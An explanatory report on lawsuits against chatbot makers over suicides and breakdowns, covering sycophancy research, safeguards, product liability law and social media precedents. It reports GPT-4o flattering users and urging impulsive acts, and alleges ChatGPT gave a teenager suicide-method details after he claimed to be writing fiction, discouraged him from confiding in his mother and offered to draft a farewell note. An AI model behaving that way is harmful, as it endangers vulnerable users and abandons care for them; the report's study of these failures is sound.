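# How lawsuits and bereaved parents shape chatbot safety

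## How do chatbots, their safeguards and injury lawsuits work?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, statistical systems that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, overdoses, killings and mental breakdowns, and some bereaved parents have campaigned for new rules. The suits rely largely on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries that defective products cause.

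Some chatbots are companions, which their makers design or market for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. Examples include Replika, which *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes as the most popular in the United States, and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant for things like schoolwork, recipes and computer code. The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in a case against OpenAI, also distinguishes the two types by how they are marketed. But people use general assistants for personal matters as well as tasks. According to the group, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide, had first turned to ChatGPT for homework. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on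 what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier.

### How training produces an agreeable chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example conversations with good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's scores combine many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

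The last of those signals can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or in danger. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. The company found that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Before the launch, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI concluded that the ratings and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

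*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when RLHF makes sycophancy worse. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a score, r. In the idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When β is small, the rate at which the model endorses a user's false belief changes by roughly β times the covariance between endorsement and score, so sycophancy grows if endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When β is larger, comparing averages is no longer enough, because a few endorsing answers with extreme scores can outweigh the rest. Training has little to amplify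 if the model almost never endorsed the false belief beforehand.

Users' tastes may explain less of this than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found pressure to agree in only parts of the preference data, often where agreement was appropriate. These findings are consistent with the mathematics, which describes when preference training adds to sycophancy but not how much was there before. The three models are far smaller than leading commercial chatbots, so the proportions may not apply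 to those chatbots. If they do, more of the responsibility lies, as Yang and colleagues argue, with the developer, who picks the training examples.

### Agreement, memory and a human manner

People tend to like sycophantic chatbots, which gives their makers little commercial reason to correct them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic answers more.

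Longer use seems to shift where people look for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to consult the chatbot and to consult friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. These effects are small, but unlike many commercial chatbots, those in the trial kept no memory of earlier sessions.

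Memory lets a chatbot carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 students and gave five models a profile distilled from those chats. Agreement rose by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly in the other two, including the newer GPT 5.1. The effect therefore depends on the model, which fits OpenAI's remark that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that there was no evidence it did so broadly.

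The evidence that a human-like manner affects users is weaker still. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answers between warm and machine-like, it made no significant difference to people's judgements. In the Replika trial, 183 people either chatted with the companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), though users who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot use researchers assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. That link could run either way, since lonely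 people may chat more. Averages across ordinary volunteers also cannot rule out severe harm to a few users, which is what the lawsuits allege.

### Where a maker can intervene

A company can act at many points between building a model and retiring it. OpenAI has described most of them in public:

- Training can teach a model to refuse self-harm instructions and steer the user towards help, as OpenAI says it has done since early 2023 in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).
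- Written behaviour rules set out how the model should act; OpenAI's are the Model Spec, the starting point for its training according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
- Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can flag worrying messages or block an answer that breaks the rules.
- Routing hands a sensitive conversation to another model, such as the slower "reasoning" models that OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) proposed for users in acute distress.
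- Crisis-line messages point the user to a service such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line.
- Age assurance means any method of estimating or checking a user's age, from behavioural prediction to identity documents; OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the hours at which someone is active among its signals, and lets a wrongly classified adult correct the error with a selfie.
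- Parental controls, which ChatGPT gained on 29 September 2025 according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), let a parent link accounts with a teenager and switch off features such as memory.
- Human review puts a flagged case before trained staff, and under the system that The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) describes, parents then receive a warning without details of the chat.
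- Withdrawal takes a model away from users, though not always from everyone: GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed open to outside developers, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records.

Each of these can fail. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. A company can respond with a narrow patch, which stops the known failure but leaves closely related ones in place. A durable change covers related failures, stays in place when new models are released and is hard for the company to reverse.

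### What an injured person has to prove

A wrongful-death suit is a civil claim by a dead person's family or estate against someone they allege caused the death. People who survive an injury can sue on their own behalf. In either case, the plaintiff (the side that sues) generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same circumstances. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused harm. Under strict liability, a maker is liable for injuries its defective product causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Whether software counts as a product is in dispute. A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line, rather than an error in making one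 item. Failure to warn is a claim that a maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about. Plaintiffs commonly plead several of these together, because a jury may reject one and accept another.

Courts generally use one of two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the Raine complaint pleads a defect in these terms. Under the risk-benefit test, courts consider whether a safer design was feasible and whether the added safety would have justified the expense, any loss of usefulness and any new danger. California recognises both tests, but its courts reserve the consumer-expectations test for products whose safety people can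 judge from everyday experience. Under California's risk-benefit test, since the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

The risk-benefit test is hard to apply to language models. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who has written that nobody can say precisely why a model chooses one word over another. An engineer can point to the missing guard on a saw, but a chatbot's sentence doesn't come from a rule that a programmer wrote. However, a plaintiff doesn't have to show how to redesign the sentence. The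 safer design could be a stricter classifier, an age check or an automatic end to the conversation. The two sides would then argue about the drawbacks of each, such as false alarms, lost privacy and adults being treated as children.

Under any legal theory, the plaintiff must also connect the company's conduct or the defect to the injury. In California, as Ayanian explains for negligence, the conduct or defect must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only one.

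### From complaint to settlement

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. California state courts call the equivalent a demurrer. In such a motion, a company may invoke constitutional free-speech protection or Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide, a federal court in Florida denied part of a motion to dismiss in May 2025. The ruling let claims proceed but did not decide whether the chatbot had harmed the boy.

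Claims that survive go to discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over documents and give sworn testimony. Discovery can help families a lot because the company normally holds the test results, the staff warnings and the record of what its classifiers flagged. National Law Review expects discovery and expert analysis to show which further safeguards were feasible. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. Otherwise the case goes to trial, usually before a jury, and the loser may appeal.

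When many people bring similar claims, a court can set up a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages the cases together but each remains separate. The San Francisco Superior Court did this in February 2026 with twelve suits against OpenAI. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according to the local outlet Focal News in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Such proceedings often lead to a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case that the court or the parties choose to indicate how similar cases may turn out. The verdict does not normally bind the other plaintiffs, but it helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

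The parties can settle at any of these stages. In a typical private settlement, the defendant pays, the plaintiff drops the claim, nobody admits fault and the terms stay confidential. The settlement doesn't have to require any change to the product. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its order, so a party that violates it can face court penalties.

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, sue on behalf of the state, usually under consumer-protection law. They can seek civil penalties and an order to change the company's conduct. A private plaintiff seeking compensation for an injury has to prove its cause, but in an attorney general's suit a misleading claim about safety may be enough, without proof that it led to any one death. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate state courts but with the same outside lawyers.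 Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge was that the company had made unfounded claims of safety, and that a second concerned its collection of children's data. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day, each over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to one person.

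## What did earlier lawsuits against social media companies establish?

Families were suing social media companies over deaths and injuries years before the first suits against chatbot makers, but Section 230 often stopped them. A typical complaint blamed a company for what one user had posted and another had seen, and the law rules out that kind of claim. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the law also protected a website's recommendations and notifications. A man had died after buying heroin from someone he met through the site's message boards, and his mother argued that these features had steered him to the boards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against her because the features merely helped users communicate with one another.

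Two years later, the same court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over the design of a service rather than over what its users had posted.

### The speed filter case

On 28 May 2017 three young men, two aged 17 and one aged 20, died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's real speed over a photo or video. The parents of two of them sued Snap, the app's maker, in May 2019. They alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed of 100 miles an hour or more. They also alleged that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, a petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work.

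A district court dismissed the case under Section 230 in February 2020, and the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 May 2021. Judge Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, applied the court's existing test, under which Section 230 protects a company only if three things are true:

1. The company provides an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker.
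3. The information at issue came from someone else.

Snap met the first condition but not the other two. The parents accused it of breaching a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which is separate from a publisher's decisions about what to publish. Snap could have met that duty without changing its users' posts, for example by removing the filter. It had also built the filter and reward system itself, so the claim did not depend on information from anyone else.

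Snap objected that the filter mattered only because users could share their speed with others. Wardlaw replied that publishing plays some part in almost everything Snap does, so its role in these events could not by itself give Snap immunity. But the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the young men other users' videos of dangerous driving, even if those videos had encouraged them. EFF, a digital-rights group, emphasised that a company might lose its immunity for a defective tool only if the claim did not blame it for what users made with the tool.

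*The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (Goldman, 2021) describes two ways to read the court's opinion. On the broad reading, Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. On the narrow reading, which Goldman thought more likely, it still applies when the alleged defect works through other people's content, as it would in most lawsuits. Goldman also expected the parents to lose in the end. The Ninth Circuit had not decided whether they had adequately alleged that the filter caused the crash.

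The speed filter was a fairly easy case, because driving at 113 miles an hour is dangerous whether or not anyone posts the video. An endless feed is harder to classify because it consists largely of other people's posts. Two judges in California faced that problem in autumn 2023.

### Two rulings on the same apps

By then hundreds of young people and their parents had sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Snap, TikTok's owner ByteDance and YouTube's owner Google. They alleged that the companies had designed their services to make minors use them compulsively, and that this had led to depression, eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. The California state cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles as a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5255. The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as a multidistrict litigation, the federal equivalent, numbered MDL 3047. The federal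 litigation also included more than 140 actions on behalf of school districts and joint suits by over thirty state attorneys general.

Kuhl ruled on the companies' demurrer in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* on 13 October 2023. She rejected all the product liability claims because she did not regard the platforms as products. They were not tangible, and their algorithms gave each user a different experience. She also thought the usual tests for a design defect would not work. Everyone expects a lawnmower to cut grass without injuring their feet, but a grandmother may use social media to see family photographs while a business uses it to find customers. A jury would therefore have no single expectation to measure the design against. Kuhl also thought the law should examine the companies' conduct, because the plaintiffs were complaining of something the companies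 had allegedly done on purpose.

Kuhl therefore let the case continue as ordinary negligence. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies knew from their own and outside research that heavy use could harm minors. The companies objected that the plaintiffs had not said which company harmed them, and compared them to a teenager who sues every high school he attended. Kuhl left that dispute for a later stage. Section 230 did not bar the negligence claim, because endless scrolling, night-time notifications and appearance-altering filters allegedly did harm regardless of what a child was looking at.

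On free speech, Kuhl compared the design features to the paper and print of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, not the poems. She also relied on a 1975 case about a radio contest that sent listeners racing through city streets and led to a fatal crash. The California Supreme Court held the station liable even though it had created the danger through speech. Kuhl also allowed a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the risks of its platforms to proceed, but she rejected the related misrepresentation claim because no plaintiff alleged having relied on Meta's assurances of safety.

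Gonzalez Rogers ruled a month later, on 14 November. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), she criticised both sides' all-or-nothing arguments and considered each alleged defect separately. For Section 230, she asked whether the company could fix the defect without changing how it published other people's content. Section 230 did not bar claims about age checks and parental notification, because a company can do both without removing any posts. It also did not bar claims about filters, which may harm children who see their own altered faces even if they never share the picture.

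It did bar the claim over endless feeds, because limiting a feed would mean publishing less. It also barred the claim over algorithms that choose what to show each user. The plaintiffs argued that these algorithms existed to hold children's attention rather than to select information. Gonzalez Rogers held that the motive did not matter if the conduct was identical to publishing.

Gonzalez Rogers drew some fine distinctions. In an earlier case, a court had let a girl sue Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, after it matched her with a man who abused her. The court reasoned that Section 230 did not apply because no content existed when Omegle made the match. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that reasoning but barred the claim that social media companies had recommended children's accounts to adult strangers. She treated those recommendations as publishing because a profile already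 exists when a company recommends it.

She also considered whether each function of a platform was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression, rather than deciding whether the whole platform was a product or a service, and she let part of the product liability case go ahead. Section 230 did not bar the failure-to-warn claims either, since a company could tell users about the dangers it knew of without changing any post. Kuhl had rejected the equivalent claims because the plaintiffs had pleaded them as product liability, but had left open whether they could plead a failure to warn as ordinary negligence.

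| What the plaintiffs complained of | Kuhl, state court | Gonzalez Rogers, federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Defective products | Platforms are not products | Decided function by function; part goes ahead |
| Endless feeds | Can support negligence | Section 230 bars the claim |
| Notifications | Can support negligence | Section 230 bars the claim over users' posts; the First Amendment bars it over the company's own messages |
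| Appearance-altering filters | Can support negligence | Neither law bars the claim |
| Weak age checks and parental supervision | Can support negligence | Neither law bars the claim |

Some of the differences between the two judges' rulings are procedural. A California state judge cannot dismiss part of a claim on a demurrer, so one sound theory of negligence let the whole negligence claim proceed, even though Kuhl acknowledged that some allegations, such as those about posts promoting anorexia, could be read as attacks on content. Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, could remove individual alleged defects from the case.

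But the two judges also disagreed about the law. Kuhl thought the plaintiffs might prove that an endless feed was harmful regardless of its content, whereas Gonzalez Rogers regarded the feed as a way of publishing. Her approach is close to Goldman's narrow reading of *Lemmon*. It was not always easy to apply. She barred the claim over missing default time limits but later listed it among the claims that remained.

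Neither ruling established that social media had harmed anyone. In December 2023, the companies asked for permission to appeal the federal ruling early, according to Law360's *Social Media Firms Seek Interlocutory Appeal In Adolescent Addiction MDL* (2023). They wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether product liability law applies to digital services at all.

On 15 October 2024, Gonzalez Rogers let most of the state attorneys general's claims proceed, although she described Section 230 as a fairly significant limitation on them, according to Tech Policy Press. The states had an advantage because they also accused Meta of deceiving the public about addiction and mental health, and those claims concerned Meta's own statements rather than other people's content. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to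 Dismiss* also let some claims by school districts and local governments continue.

### The results of 2026

The first trial in the California proceeding was a bellwether. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before trial, in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. Meta and Google went before a jury in Kuhl's court.

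On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and YouTube, that they had failed to warn of the dangers, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. The jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They also awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. California allows punitive damages only after a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. The $6 million total is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

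A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $375 million, in a suit by the state's attorney general. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The award consisted of civil penalties under consumer-protection law, so the state, unlike K.G.M., did not have to prove what had made any particular child ill.

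Internal documents were important in both trials. In a negligence case they can show that a company foresaw the harm, and in a deception case they can show that it knew its public statements were misleading. The complaint before Kuhl, for example, describes Snap's own 2018 research on Streaks, a feature that counts how many days in a row two users have sent each other pictures. Over a third of users reportedly said that keeping a Streak going was extremely or very important, and some described the stress as intolerable. At the Los Angeles trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury Meta documents about attracting and keeping young users, and questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, about them.

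Such documents are better evidence of what a company knew than of what happened to one user. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes, including her home life. The jury had to weigh that argument against her history, which will differ from the next plaintiff's.

The federal court had chosen a suit by the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, for its first trial. The district wanted compensation for what it had spent on students' mental health problems. It settled in May 2026, so no jury decided whether a school system can recover such costs.

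A judge decided the second stage of the New Mexico case without a jury. On 6 August 2026 the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, which brought the total in the case to $942 million. The $567 million is for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that Meta must also put new protections for teenagers in place on Facebook and Instagram over the next five years.

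The legal basis for the order was public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). A public nuisance is an activity that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community, and states have long used the doctrine against polluters. The judge compared Meta's platforms to factories (ABC News, 2026, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*). The order required Meta to add child safeguards, whereas the damages awarded to K.G.M. in Los Angeles only gave it a financial reason to change Instagram. Meta also settled with a group of states in August 2026.

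In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a still larger award, $25 billion, in a different dispute. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* attributes that sum to false statements about data privacy, so the award is not evidence of whether addictive design harms children.

The March verdicts and the August order all came from trial courts. In March, Google said it would appeal against the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta said it would appeal against the New Mexico one. The Los Angeles verdict could be overturned under Section 230 because K.G.M.'s lawyers relied partly on endless feeds, which Kuhl had allowed as a basis for negligence but Gonzalez Rogers had excluded from the federal cases. If the appeal courts agree with Gonzalez Rogers, later plaintiffs will have to base their cases on fewer features.

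### What passed to the chatbot cases

Some of the lawyers who sued social media companies later sued chatbot companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents families in the social media litigation, also represented the mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024. In November 2025 it helped bring seven suits against OpenAI.

The social media plaintiffs alleged that companies had built their services to maximise the time children spent on them, and listed safer alternatives such as effective age checks, parental controls and session time limits. The chatbot plaintiffs likewise allege that the makers put engagement ahead of safety, and they ask for many of the same safeguards. They point to features such as flattery, memory and a human-like manner, whereas the social media plaintiffs pointed to endless feeds and Streaks.

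Lawyers also hope to use internal documents in the same way, to show what a chatbot maker knew before someone was hurt. Chatbot plaintiffs can often point to particular messages, which can be more specific evidence than the patterns of use over several years that social media plaintiffs usually have to rely on.

The main legal difference between social media and chatbots is who writes the content. On social media, other users write most of what a child sees, which is why the plaintiffs had to separate design from content. A chatbot's maker generates the words itself, and Wardlaw wrote in *Lemmon* that internet companies remain liable for content they create or develop. That makes Section 230 a weaker defence for a chatbot company, but it may strengthen the free-speech defence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Section 230 did not protect Snap over the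 awards it sends to frequent users, because Snap had created the messages. But the court dismissed the claim over their timing, holding that the First Amendment protects a company's choice of when to send its own speech.

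## Who has sued chatbot makers, and what do they allege?

The first wrongful-death suit over an AI chatbot involved a 14-year-old boy and a companion chatbot. Two years later, most suits involve ChatGPT, many of the users were adults, and some plaintiffs never used a chatbot. The table lists the main private cases. None appears to have reached a jury by early December 2026, so the plaintiffs' accounts remain allegations.

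| Filed | Case | Defendants | Alleged harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Garcia* | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| August 2025 | *Raine* | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Suicide of a 16-year-old | In the San Francisco coordinated proceeding since February 2026 |
| November 2025 | Seven suits filed together | OpenAI, Altman | Four suicides, three mental breakdowns | In the coordinated proceeding since February 2026 |
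| December 2025 | *First County Bank* | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft | Killing of a woman by her son | In the coordinated proceeding since February 2026 |
| December 2025 | *Lyons* | OpenAI | Suicide of the same son | Federal judge refused to pause it, April 2026 |
| March 2026 | *Gavalas* | Google | Suicide of a 36-year-old | Filed in federal court in California |
| 2026 | Florida State University shooting | OpenAI | Mass shooting by a user | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss it |
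| October 2026 | *Habib* | OpenAI | Suicide of a 15-year-old | In the coordinated proceeding by December 2026 |

### The Character.AI suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died that February after months of talking to the company's chatbot characters, mainly one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem like real people, drew him into sexual and romantic role-play, and did too little when he mentioned suicide. She also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. On 21 May 2025 the judge let her proceed against Google as well, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025).

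Garcia's lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group now called Tech Justice Law. They also represented two Texas families who sued Character Technologies in December 2024. One family alleged that a character had told a 17-year-old autistic boy that it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time. The other alleged that the app had exposed a girl to sexual content from the age of nine. Neither child had died, so the suits already covered harms other than suicide. Three more suits followed in September 2025, including one by the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died by suicide in 2023.

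By November 2025 the two groups had six cases against the company in federal courts, according to their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

All of these cases involved children and a companion chatbot. Adam Raine, whose parents sued in August 2025, was also a child, but he had been using a general-purpose assistant.

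### How the Raine complaint turns a chat history into legal claims

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project and Edelson PC, a Chicago law firm, prepared their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). According to the complaint, their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and numbness, and in December he mentioned suicide. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell note. He made several attempts in the weeks before his death on 11 April 2025, and told ChatGPT about them.

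The chat history is evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to one user. The parents' lawyers combine it with information about OpenAI's moderation software, behaviour rules and testing to claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

**Flagged messages.** According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to concern self-harm, flagged 377 of Adam's messages. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory had also stored that he was 16.

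The lawyers use these figures to support several claims. For negligence, the figures suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, and for failure to warn, that it knew of a danger. For design defect, they suggest that the software could detect a crisis but that OpenAI had not set it up to end the conversation, alert a parent or bring in a trained person.

However, the lawyers do not explain how they obtained the scores before discovery. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it recorded at the time. The software also gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which his parents say showed his preparations. That score supports their argument that the safeguard was defective, but makes it harder to argue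 that OpenAI's systems recognised the danger that night.

The parents point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics or the text of a copyrighted book, and that it refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. For the risk-benefit test, they argue that OpenAI could have built a safer design with an equally firm stop for conversations about suicide.

The comparison is imperfect because a request for lyrics is easy to recognise and refusing it hurts nobody, whereas ending a conversation with a suicidal person could leave them more alone. But OpenAI could have made its chatbot refuse to give information about suicide methods while continuing the conversation, and the copyright example is better evidence for that change than for ending the conversation.

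Under the consumer-expectations test, the parents argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him instructions for self-harm. They also argue that several features were defects because they fostered dependence. They point to memory, which OpenAI had switched on by default, and to ChatGPT's expressions of empathy, flattery and constant offers to continue the conversation. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

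OpenAI's Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to provide crisis resources. According to the complaint, it also required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent. The parents argue that ChatGPT could not reliably refuse suicidal requests if it was not allowed to find out which requests were suicidal. They cite an exchange in which ChatGPT at first resisted a question about suicide methods but answered it after their son Adam said he was creating a fictional character. ChatGPT had earlier suggested fiction as a possible reason for asking. The parents also object that the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but only to "take extra care" with requests involving suicide.

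In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to focus on how these rules had changed. They alleged that OpenAI's earlier guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, the company allegedly replaced that instruction with one to keep the conversation going. In February 2025, two months before Adam's death, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content. The Raines had originally described contradictory rules that OpenAI wrote in a hurry, but in the amended complaint they accuse the company of weakening a safeguard on purpose, which would strengthen their case for punitive damages if they can prove it.

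The complaint alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new version of its Gemini model. It also alleges that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. The lawyers base these claims on press reports and statements by current and former employees.

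This evidence supports the claim that OpenAI was careless, but it relates only indirectly to Adam's death. The team that described its testing as "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, so more time might not have led it to examine conversations about suicide. Adam started using ChatGPT four months after the launch, and OpenAI had time to correct the model before he died.

The complaint contains more direct evidence about how OpenAI tested for self-harm. GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. In August 2025 OpenAI published results for its successor, GPT-5, which included GPT-4o's score of 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests may have used different questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But the lower score fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards become less reliable in long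 conversations, and Adam's conversations were very long.

The parents also allege that OpenAI was negligent in not adding age checks or parental controls. In their failure-to-warn claim, they argue that nobody told families that a homework tool could foster dependence or that its safeguards were easy to get around. They say a warning would have let them supervise or stop Adam's use of ChatGPT. To win on this claim, they wouldn't have to show that OpenAI could have built a better chatbot, but they would have to persuade a jury that a warning would have made a difference.

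Besides the wrongful-death claim for their own loss, the parents bring a survival action for the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, including one for his suffering before he died. They also accuse OpenAI of unfair business practices, partly because ChatGPT allegedly acted as a psychotherapist without a licence.

Apart from money, the Raines asked the court to order:

- age verification, parental consent and parental controls
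- an automatic end to conversations about methods, and refusals that users cannot get around
- reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- warnings about psychological dependence
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor
- deletion of models and training data that OpenAI had built from conversations with Adam and other minors without proper safeguards.

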